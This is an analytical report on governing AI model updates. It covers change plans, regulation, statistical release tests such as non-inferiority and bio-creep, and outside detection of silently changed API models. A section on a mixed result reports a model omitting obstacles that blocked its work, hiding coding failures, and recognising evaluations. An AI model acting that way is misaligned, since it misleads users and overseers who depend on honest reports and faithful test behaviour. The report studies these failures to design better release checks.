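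The plan covers behaviors that could cause harms users would struggle to notice, and behaviors that can get worse when another improves. Someone who believes a false statement won't complain when the assistant agrees with it. A company can make its assistant safer by having it refuse more requests, so the plan also limits refusals. The FDA's proposed tests likewise count excessive refusal as a failure. The plan also covers following instructions about format, which matters to businesses that feed the assistant's answers into other software.

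The 2-point margin is a judgment, and another figure could be reasonable. It also determines how much testing the plan needs. With 1,000 prompts per version, an update that left the 10% rate of false agreement unchanged would fail about two times in three because the result would be too uncertain. With 10,000 prompts per version, it would almost always pass.

The margin for emergencies is smaller because one failure can cost a life. Even so, a rise from 2% to 3% means half as many failures again. A margin of half a point would protect users better, but at 10,000 prompts a harmless update would fail it nearly three times in ten. A company that wanted the tighter margin would have to pay for more prompts. (These figures treat the two versions' answers as independent.)

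Testing three versions on five sets of prompts produces 150,000 answers, so another AI model would have to grade most of them. The FDA's discussion paper would hold an AI grader to the same standard of independence as a human expert, according to Innolitics. At the least, the company should not use a grader that also scored answers during training, because the update would have learned to produce answers that grader scores highly. The company should also use the same version of the grader throughout the plan. Otherwise, a change in grading could look like a change in the assistant's behavior.

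For a product with a billion users, the 1% stage would include ten million people, enough to reveal common faults within three days. The week at 10% allows time to find faults that appear only in long conversations or after repeated use. A company with 100,000 users would have only 1,000 in the first stage, so it would need to make that stage larger or longer.

The burden of proof changes after release, when the company rolls the update back on evidence that would not yet prove harm, because returning to the old version causes little disruption. Requiring two bad days in a row reduces false alarms but exposes users to a faulty update for an extra day. The people who signed the update can also order a rollback on judgment alone, since five measures will miss many problems. To apply the trigger, the company needs graders to read a sample of real conversations, as in the FDA's idea of clinician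 review. Reading them raises privacy concerns, and emergencies are rare enough in ordinary chats that the sample might contain too few to judge.

The notice rule follows Ferrario and Hatherley's proposal to set thresholds for telling users about a change, based on what each group of users needs to know. The rule also covers improvements. A user who double-checks everything the assistant says about medicine may be able to check less after a good update, but only if someone explains what changed.

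The head of evaluation should not report to the head of product, who has more to gain from a release. The outside evaluator signs the plan rather than each update, because an evaluator who had to sign each update could hold up every release. The company would still decide whether an update fits the plan, which is also the main weakness of the FDA's system.

### How wide to make the envelope

This envelope is fairly narrow. OpenAI made about five major updates a year to GPT-4o, and a single excluded adjustment would have sent any of them to review. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days of review time. At that pace, reviewing a year's five updates one after another would take 450 days of review. Reviewing a chatbot update could be much quicker, but any delay would hold back improvements and tempt the company to make changes through parts of the product the plan left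 out, much as the Chamber of Commerce expects device makers to design around category lines.

A broad envelope might permit any training "to improve helpfulness and tone". It would cause few delays, but it would have allowed the April 2025 update. The company would depend entirely on its tests, which cover only the behaviors it thought to check.

Review is most useful when someone works out what side effects a new kind of change could have and writes tests for them, so the plan should permit a change without further review when existing tests already cover its likely side effects. Adding more programming examples to the training data would probably qualify, but adding a training signal based on users' ratings would not, at least until the company had a good test for flattery. After several updates using such a signal had gone well, the company and the outside evaluator could amend the plan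 to permit them. Starting with a narrow plan and widening it seems better than starting with a broad one, because the company can predict the early delays but not the side effects of an unfamiliar change. But a company that did this alone might fall behind its competitors, so narrow plans may not last unless customers demand them or the law requires them.

### What the law requires when a model changes

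Neither the EU nor California requires a change plan for a general chatbot. The closest legal equivalent, in the EU's AI Act, applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects such a system's compliance or intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to systems that "continue to learn" after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. A chatbot whose weights stay fixed between updates may not count as continuing to learn, but it may not need the exemption, because a change foreseen in the original assessment is not a substantial modification.

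The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The test for a substantial modification is also too coarse to catch many regressions. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that retraining can change how much users should trust a system, or how well it works for one group of people, without requiring a new assessment.

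General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act, whose duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's guidelines treat any further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life cycle, so an update doesn't count as a new model. Developers of the most capable models must still assess "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms, throughout that life cycle. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how to do this.

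The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, turns the code into commitments that a developer could adopt. During development, the developer would run light checks after each phase of later training and before giving the model new tools. It would repeat the full risk assessment before any material change to the model's capabilities, tendencies, configuration or access to tools. It would also repeat the assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant had changed. These triggers are broader than many definitions of a model update because they cover much of the harness as well as the weights, but the developer has to decide which changes are material.

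The code mainly covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. METR lists false statements and poor reliability among the tendencies to consider, but only as possible sources of large-scale harm, so a modest increase in flattery would probably be allowed.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report, so each helps set its own reporting threshold. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could kill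 or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An update that gave millions of people slightly worse advice would not obviously count as a catastrophic risk.

### Who could be the other party

A company can easily abandon a change plan it has agreed only with itself when a competitor releases a better model. In medicine, companies agree their plans with the FDA, which can refuse to authorize a device and can act against a company that departs from its plan. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, could fill only part of this role. It receives risk reports from companies that sign the code, and under the Act the Commission can fine developers from August 2026. But the Office doesn't approve updates in advance, and its focus on large-scale harms would leave out most of the sample plan.

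An independent evaluator such as METR has the technical skill to judge whether the tests are good, but it usually depends on the developer for access to unreleased models and can't stop a release. An evaluator that objected too often might not be invited back, unless the developer had publicly committed to getting an outside signature.

Business customers have more leverage because they can take their money elsewhere. Hall Render advises companies that build medical products on someone else's model to review their contracts for control over versions, notice of updates and the right to audit. A group of large customers could also ask for a full change plan in their contracts. But they would negotiate over the failures that hurt their own businesses, such as broken formatting, and would have less reason to care whether the consumer version flatters lonely people. A model developer could put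 its promises about updates in a master file with the FDA, which could strengthen these customers' position. But filing would be voluntary, and according to Innolitics, the agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If legislators extended this rule to change plans for everyday behavior, the state could enforce a plan without approving it first. Companies might respond by promising very little, since a vague plan is hard to break. The law would therefore need at least to specify which behaviors a plan must cover and to require someone outside the company to approve the margins.

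## Testing whether an update may be released

A change plan sets margins, but a test on a limited number of prompts can only estimate whether an update stays within them. The non-inferiority test, which drug trials use to compare a new treatment with an existing one, accounts for that uncertainty. It works well for one update, one behavior and one fresh set of prompts. Developers rarely have such a simple case, because they pick each update from many candidates, measure many behaviors, release one update after another and reuse their test prompts.

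### One update and one behavior

Suppose a chat assistant makes a false statement in 5% of its factual answers, and its change plan accepts a rise of up to 1 point. Before testing an update, the developer fixes the number of prompts and the acceptable risk of passing an update that exceeds the margin, commonly 2.5%. Both versions then answer the prompts, and graders who can't tell which version wrote an answer count the failures. From these counts, the developer calculates the largest rise that remains reasonably possible:

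upper limit = (q − p) + 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

Here p and q are the observed failure rates of the old and new versions, and n is the number of prompts per version. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from test to test. The multiplier 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% risk. The update passes if the upper limit is below the margin.

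Suppose each version is tested on 10,000 prompts and the old version fails 500. An update that fails 520 passes because the upper limit is 0.8 points. An update that fails 540 does not pass, because the observed rise is only 0.4 points but the upper limit is just over 1 point.

The developer can work out the number of prompts in advance:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

In this formula, p is the expected failure rate and m is the margin. With the 1.28, an update that changes nothing has a 90% chance of passing. For a 5% failure rate and a 1-point margin, n is 10.5 × 0.095 / 0.0001, or about 10,000 prompts per version. Because the formula divides by m², a half-point margin would require about 40,000 prompts per version.

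An update usually changes the failure rate, though. If it raises the true rate by half a point, which is half the margin the plan allows, the developer needs about 42,000 prompts per version for the same chance of passing. If it lowers the rate by half a point, about 4,200 are enough.

These figures assume independent prompts. Ten rewordings of the same question give much less information than ten different questions, because a model that gets one wording wrong will probably get most of the others wrong too.

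Testing both versions on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed. The difference in their failure rates then depends only on prompts where one version fails and the other doesn't. If their failures were unrelated, the versions would differ in this way on 9.5% of prompts. If they mostly fail on the same prompts and differ on only 3%, about 3,200 prompts are enough.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a way to test updates with fewer expert labels. When two versions of a diagnostic program give the same diagnosis, they are either both right or both wrong. Their error rates therefore can't differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If enough cases show that this share is below the allowed margin, the update passes without any expert labels. Otherwise, experts check a sample of the disagreements. Balachandran replayed such tests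 on 785 pairs of old and new models, and 56% of the harmless updates passed with no expert labels. Among the updates that needed labels, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when cases were labeled at random.

The method doesn't work for ordinary chat because two replies almost never match word for word. Balachandran excludes open-ended text that someone has to grade. A chatbot developer could use the method for multiple-choice questions or for requests with one correct output. Even then, random variation would produce disagreements unrelated to the update.

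### Why finding no harm is not enough

A developer in a hurry may prefer to release an update unless a test finds statistically significant harm. This rule rewards poor testing, because small tests rarely find significant harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an update lowers a score by 20 points, the plan allows a drop of at most 5, and the standard error is 10. The no-harm-found rule releases this update 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a non-inferiority test.

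The no-harm-found rule gets worse as an update is tested on more slices, meaning parts of the workload such as a language or a group of customers. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that slightly exceeded its tolerance on one slice and improved every other slice. With 512 test examples per slice, the rule released the update in 92.7% of trials when there was one slice and in 99.7% when there were 32. It became more lenient because it used the usual correction for multiple tests, which requires stronger evidence of harm on each slice as the number of slices grows. A simpler rule, which releases an update if every observed score is within tolerance, released this one about 41% of the time.

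When the update had to pass a non-inferiority test on every slice, it was released in 2.6% of trials with 32 slices. This approach doesn't need a correction for the number of slices, because an update that performs too badly on one slice has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice's test (the risk Zhang and colleagues chose), and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all of them.

Requiring an update to pass every test does make a good update more likely to be rejected. If an unchanged model has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. To raise that to 90%, the developer in the earlier example would need about 15,200 prompts per behavior for each version instead of 10,000. With twenty behaviors, it would need about 19,400. A developer can therefore afford a long list of required tests when an AI model can grade the answers,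 but less easily when a doctor has to assess each one.

The procedure that Zhang and colleagues propose keeps the exact old model in service if an update fails any of the tests. They tried it on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. It rejected every update, including some in which further training had improved average accuracy, because there were only 35 to 37 test images of each digit and the tolerance was 3 points. The fallback therefore works, but a strict rule with little data can block every improvement.

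### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers usually train several candidate versions, test them all and keep the one with the best score. That score overstates the version's quality, because the version was chosen partly for its luck on the test prompts. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true failure rate of 10%, and each answers 1,000 prompts. If luck varies independently between candidates, the best one will typically show a failure rate of about 7.6%, but it will still fail 10% of the time on new prompts.

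A bad update can pass a release test by the same luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and tested each one properly. Releasing any candidate that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the test's permitted error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A developer can also compare any number of candidates on one set of prompts, choose one, and test it once on another set.

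*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) also uses separate data to choose an update and to test it, but makes fuller use of scarce labels. The program considers up to 173 small changes to a two-category prediction model, such as a new decision threshold or a mix with another model. It typically divides 1,800 labeled cases into three parts, picks the best change using two of them, and tests that change on the third. It repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. It then combines the three sets of test results and randomly resamples them 20,000 times to see how much the measured gain varies. It accepts the update only if 95% of the resamples show a gain of more than half a point.

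Sunaryono calls an accepted update a false improvement if it does no better than the old model on data that played no part in the decision. On the main collection of 11 datasets, false improvements made up 19.1% of the updates accepted by a naive rule that accepted any rise in score, compared with 1.1% of those accepted by BRIDGE. Many of the errors came from small gains. The naive rule accepted all 459 updates in that collection that appeared to gain 1 point or less, and 164 of them were false improvements. BRIDGE accepted none of the 459.

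BRIDGE also rejects many good updates. Per 100 decisions in the same collection, it accepted 25 updates whose real gain exceeded half a point, while the naive rule accepted about 60. Setting aside a third of the 1,800 cases for judging produced about as few false improvements (1.3%) as BRIDGE, but it accepted only 14 updates of any kind per 100 decisions, compared with 26 for BRIDGE. BRIDGE's main advantage over this simpler method is that it wastes less data, which matters more for a hospital with a few thousand records than for a chatbot developer that can write more prompts.

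The evidence comes from conventional models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records, not from language models. BRIDGE also judges an update on one measure at a time. In a test on old clinical data, the measure counted one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. The updates that BRIDGE accepted raised the number of flagged patients per 1,000 from 98 to 386, with 91 more correct flags and 197 more false alarms. This was a clear improvement by the chosen measure, but a clinic might not have the staff to see four times as many patients, so a plan should also set limits on the measures that an update isn't meant to improve.

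### Bio-creep over a series of updates

Bio-creep can occur even when every test result is correct. Suppose a plan compares each update only with the latest release and allows a loss of 3 percentage points. Ten accepted updates that each raise the rate of false agreement by 2 points would take it from 10% to 30%. Chance alone would rarely cause such a rise. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 2 points, ten updates would typically leave it about 6 points above or below its starting point. A 20-point rise needs a consistent cause, such as training that rewards answers users like, or a developer who keeps accepting small losses to cut costs.

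Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for diagnostic software with two measures, sensitivity and specificity. Under their rule, an update is acceptable relative to an earlier model if it is no worse than that model by more than the margin on every measure and better on at least one:

score(new, k) ≥ score(old, k) − margin(k) for every measure k, and score(new, k) > score(old, k) for at least one k

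When a developer applies the rule repeatedly, a second version can be acceptable relative to the first, and a third relative to the second, even though the third is worse than the first on both measures.

Feng and colleagues compared several policies for applying this rule. Reset compares each update with the latest approved version, and Baseline compares it with the original. Two other policies require an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far, and also limit errors over the whole series.

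The simpler of the two, called BAC for "bad approval count", keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds below 0.2. This limit serves as a budget. Each test uses part of it, and that part becomes available again once the test falls outside the window. If 15 tests shared the budget equally, each would have an error risk of about 1.3%. Reducing the risk from 2.5% to 1.3% would raise the number of prompts in the earlier example from about 10,000 to 11,600, so protection against lucky passes requires fairly few extra prompts. The other policy, BABR, enlarges the budget each time a version proves better than the previous best, which lets a developer with a record of real improvements release updates faster.

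The simulations used a margin of 5 points, and the table gives averages over 50 runs of each scenario. In a scenario of steady decline, the developer proposed 200 updates. Each was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures alternated between updates. Any one update was therefore acceptable, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another scenario, the developer's 100 proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds.

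| Policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rises and falls: updates approved | Rises and falls: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Reset (compare with latest) | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Baseline (compare with original) | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| BAC | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

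Under Reset, sensitivity fell by more than 7 points in the steady decline, and specificity fell by almost as much. Baseline prevented this, but it did badly when the model first improved and then got worse. By then the original was so easy to beat that Baseline approved almost half the proposals, including many that undid earlier gains. The error-controlling policies did well in both scenarios. Much of the benefit probably comes from comparing each update with all earlier versions, which a developer can do without the more complicated budget.

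Cautious policies also delay good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current model on both measures, approving everything gave an average specificity of 79.0% over the run, against 77.0% for Reset and 75.3% for BAC. According to Feng and colleagues, BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. One possible solution they suggest is for experts to review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the policy. The expiry date in the sample plan serves the same purpose.

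The policies also assume that the better of two models will stay better. In another simulation, each proposal was worse than the current model on average but better at certain times, as might happen if the mix of patients changed with the seasons. BAC approved some of these proposals at the wrong time, and specificity averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.1% when the model was never updated.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method for changing populations. It keeps a range of approval strategies, from cautious to eager, and gives more weight to those that would have done well on recent cases. The software can also decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. The average loss then stays below that penalty plus a margin, provided the population doesn't change too quickly. In tests, the method declined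 more often when drops in performance were common and approved updates quickly when conditions were stable. A diagnostic program that declines can pass the case to a doctor, but a chatbot usually has nobody to pass a question to. The method also needs a batch of cases with known answers in every round, which a chatbot developer would have to keep creating as users' questions changed.

### A better model or an easier test

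Comparing scores over a series of updates also requires comparable tests. If a developer tests the old version on last year's prompts and the new version on this year's, a rise in the score may only mean that this year's prompts are easier. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a team at the FDA, propose three measures to separate the two explanations:

learning = new model's score on new tests − old model's score on new tests

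potential = old model's score on old tests − old model's score on new tests

retention = new model's average score on earlier test sets, with older sets counting for less

The change in the published score equals learning minus potential. Suppose the score rises from 60% to 80%. If the old model also scores 80% on the new tests, learning is zero and the whole rise comes from easier tests. If the old model still scores 60% on them, the whole rise comes from improvement in the model. Retention shows whether the new model has lost something that earlier tests covered but the latest tests don't.

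Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on models that classified X-rays while the mix of patients changed. In one experiment, the mix changed gradually and the researchers trained only the network's last layer. Performance fell with each update. Learning stayed below potential throughout while retention held steady, so the model was failing to adapt to the new patients rather than forgetting the old ones. In another experiment, the mix changed faster and the model scored highest when potential was lowest. Easier images explained that score better than any improvement in the model.

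To apply the measures to a chatbot, a developer mostly needs to keep the old version available and run it on the new prompts. Tests can change within weeks. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 revised some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. OpenAI then reported GPT-6 Astra's results on the revised tests so that readers can compare later models with it on the same tests.

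Reusing the same test set makes model versions easy to compare, but its scores become less reliable as developers adjust the model in response to them. This happens even if nobody trains on the prompts, because developers keep the versions that happen to do well on them, as in the example with 100 candidates. Prompts can also leak into training data, and users' questions change until the old prompts no longer resemble them.

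Zhang and colleagues conclude that if an update fails its release test and the developer repairs it, the repaired version needs either new test data or a rule for repeat tests set in advance. A chatbot developer could keep a reserve of test prompts that the training team never sees, and tell the team only whether an update passed. Replacing some of these prompts for each update would keep the test fresh, and running both model versions on the old and new prompts would keep their results comparable.

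### A mixed result

A new version of a model is often better in some ways and worse in others. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also reports that in two tests the new model showed more of what the company calls "blocker deception", which means failing to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. According to a news report that Owen (2026) summarizes in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, it was twice as likely to hide coding failures.

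Whether such a model passes depends on how the plan combines its measures. Suppose there are ten equally important tests, and the new version is 4 points better on the test of improper actions, 1.5 points worse on each of the two tests of omitted obstacles and unchanged on the other seven. Its average is 0.1 points better, so a plan based only on the average would allow its release. A plan that required every measure to be no more than 1 point worse than in the old version would block it, as would the acceptability rule of Feng and colleagues. Their rule requires a gain on one measure, but that gain can't make up for too large a loss on another. Testing with more prompts wouldn't change the result, since it would only show more clearly that the model had become worse at reporting obstacles.

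Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest putting a fixed limit on the probability of each severe failure and letting a developer weigh the remaining drawbacks and benefits against each other. Fewer improper actions could easily outweigh an omitted obstacle if it is an ordinary drawback, such as a lost hour of a programmer's time, but if it is a severe failure, the model has to stay under the limit whatever else improves. The limit applies to the failure rate itself, not to the change from the old version, so a rate that doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% would pass under a limit of 1%, although a user who relied on the model every day might notice the difference.

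There is a good case for adding omitted obstacles to the list of measures that must not get worse. A user who believes a task is finished has little reason to check it, so this failure can hide others. But blocking the new model would have left users with a predecessor that took more improper actions. The plan should therefore rank these harms before anyone sees the results.

The improvement in workplace tasks also deserves some caution. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during the test than in real work, and running more of the same tests would not reveal the difference.

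The decision could also differ between products. OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. If the model met the margin with those instructions, a plan could allow its release in Codex while keeping the old version in products without them. The sample plan would require a review of this combination, because it doesn't allow a retrained model and a new system prompt in the same release. The reviewers would need results for the new model with and without the instructions, since a later edit to the prompt could bring the omissions back.

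## Checking from outside whether the served model has changed

A release test covers one version of a model, and customers need to know whether that version is the one answering them. Most businesses reach a model only through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer, so they can't inspect the weights or the software that runs them. A developer could follow its change plan for announced updates and make others without notice.

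Published documents would rarely reveal that a served model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI developers disclose about changes to deployed models. Seven published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind the API was the one measured. Eight kept a public changelog, which recorded launches and prices far more reliably than changes in how existing models behave. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Six of the nine had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way, which may discourage people from checking.

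A dated version name doesn't show whether the served model has changed. Some OpenAI interfaces return a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one fixed prompt about 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. The four dated versions, which customers treat as fixed, each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. A customer who treated every new code as an update would have had frequent alarms. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated.

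Providers could offer better evidence of which model they are serving. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each model version by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents. Special hardware could go further by signing every answer with proof of the weights and software that produced it, but nobody has the infrastructure to do this at commercial scale. Both approaches need the provider's cooperation, so an outsider usually has to rely on the model's answers alone.

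### Comparing answers over time

Methods for detecting changes from outside share a basic procedure. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts, saves the answers as a baseline, resends the prompts at intervals, and tests whether the new answers come from the same distribution as the baseline. Comparing single answers would not work because an unchanged model's answers vary, even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always picks the most likely next word. They vary at this setting because servers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic.

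A permutation test allows for this variation. The tester pools the old and new answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and calculates the share of splits in which the groups differ at least as much as the real ones. That share is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. If 10 of 1,000 splits produce such a difference, the p-value is 0.01.

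A developer can also run control charts on live traffic, but an outsider has to pay for every prompt. Recent research has therefore mainly aimed to get more evidence from fewer words.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before choosing a token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Changes to a model are much easier to detect from these numbers than from the text alone. Suppose an update lowers the probability of one opening word from 60% to 57%. A tester would need about 4,200 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the change from the words alone, but might need only a handful with the probabilities.

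Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They repeat this several times at each date and calculate:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

Here a₁ and b₁ are the average log probabilities of the first token in the old and new samples, and k is the number of different tokens that appear in either sample. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

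A one-letter prompt is enough because further training usually changes all the weights. An update meant to improve medical answers will also slightly change the reply to "x". In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training on one conversation. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a cheaper form of training that changes the model much less.

The method's main weakness is that it needs the probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned. OpenRouter gives access to models from many providers, and an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

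### Prompts on which two answers tie

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get almost the same sensitivity from text alone by choosing the prompts carefully. At temperature zero, most prompts have one first token that is much more likely than the rest, and a small update doesn't change it. On a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding and batch effects decide between them, so the output varies between queries. Even a tiny update can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

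To find such prompts, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The researchers used five of them, collecting 50 answers to each as the baseline and three new answers to each at every check. If two answers to a prompt are still equally likely, three new answers will match a quarter of the time, so matching answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would produce matching answers in only about one in 1,000 checks if the ties were intact.

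The researchers found suitable prompts for about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. The prompts are specific to each model, so the tester may have to search again after a change. The method also fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

### Adding up evidence with e-values

Stability Monitor, a system described by Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses the same ordinary-language prompts for every model. Each check, or fingerprint, takes 800 requests with answers a few tokens long. The system converts every answer into a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and then calculates for each prompt:

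energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

The distance between the old and new answers to a prompt is close to zero if they have the same distribution. The system adds up the distances for all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

With a 5% threshold, daily checks of an unchanged model would produce about 18 false alarms a year. To address this, Stability Monitor converts its p-values into e-values and accumulates them.

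An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the model hasn't changed. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares it to a gambler's winnings. Suppose a gambler bets $1 that the model has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. If the model is unchanged, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies to monitoring, extends this limit to a series of bets. If the gambler bets all the winnings again at every check, the chance of ever reaching $20 with an unchanged model is still at most 5%, no matter how many checks there are or when the tester stops.

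According to *E-values* (2019), any decreasing function whose area between 0 and 1 is at most 1 can convert a p-value into an e-value. The table applies one such function, e = 1/(2√p), to five invented daily checks.

| Day | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 39 |

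The total passes 20 on day 5 and raises the alarm. An ordinary 5% test would have raised it on day 2, but would also have produced the 18 false alarms a year. Starting from a total of 1, a single check would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to raise the alarm by itself.

Multiplying e-values is valid if the checks are independent, as *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes. Comparing every new sample with the same baseline makes the checks dependent, because an unusual baseline makes all the later samples look different. A tester can avoid this by collecting many baseline answers and using different ones for each check. Averaging e-values doesn't require independence if the number of checks is fixed in advance, but the average in the table is only 2.8, so an alarm would take much longer.

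A long period without a change also delays detection of a later one. After 100 checks of an unchanged model, the gambler's dollar will typically have shrunk to less than a millionth of a dollar, and after a real change the gambler would have to win back that loss before the alarm was raised. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every check and tracking either the total of all the bets or the best one. This guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms instead of limiting the chance of ever having one. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms come at least 1,000 checks apart on average, or almost three years with daily checks.

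### Cost and detection power

Researchers have tested the first two methods with a common type of test, in which they make many slightly altered copies of open models and see which ones a method can tell from the original. The detection score is the probability that an altered copy looks more different from the original than the original does from itself. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

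| Method | What it compares | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | One token of text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing | Up to 50 tokens of text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | Text | 0.88 | $67 |
| Algebra test | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.88 | $332 |

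The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The second and fourth rows come from the later study, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences between rows mean little. Even within the first study, log-probability tracking's lead over the algebra test could be due to chance. The difference in cost is far too large to be due to chance, and cost can determine whether monitoring continues. DailyBench, an earlier project that ran standard tests on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

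Stability Monitor has no comparable score. Leshin and colleagues changed a model they hosted themselves in five ways, including switching to another model family and reducing numerical precision. The system detected four of the changes at the next hourly check, but took 18 checks to detect the fifth, a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

These experiments mostly used small models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested 16 newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to see whether a reseller was secretly substituting another model. Their five prompts ask for a choice from a short list, such as a number or a color, because models differ in which options they pick most often. With 250 requests, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for the four models they examined most closely, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit.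 But detecting a small update to one model is harder than telling two models apart.

### What monitoring has found

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each 24 hours of answers with the previous 24. They flagged a change only when the tokens' probabilities had typically shifted by a factor of more than about 2.7 and the shift was far above the endpoint's usual level. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. This strict rule reduced false alarms but would have missed small updates and gradual rollouts.

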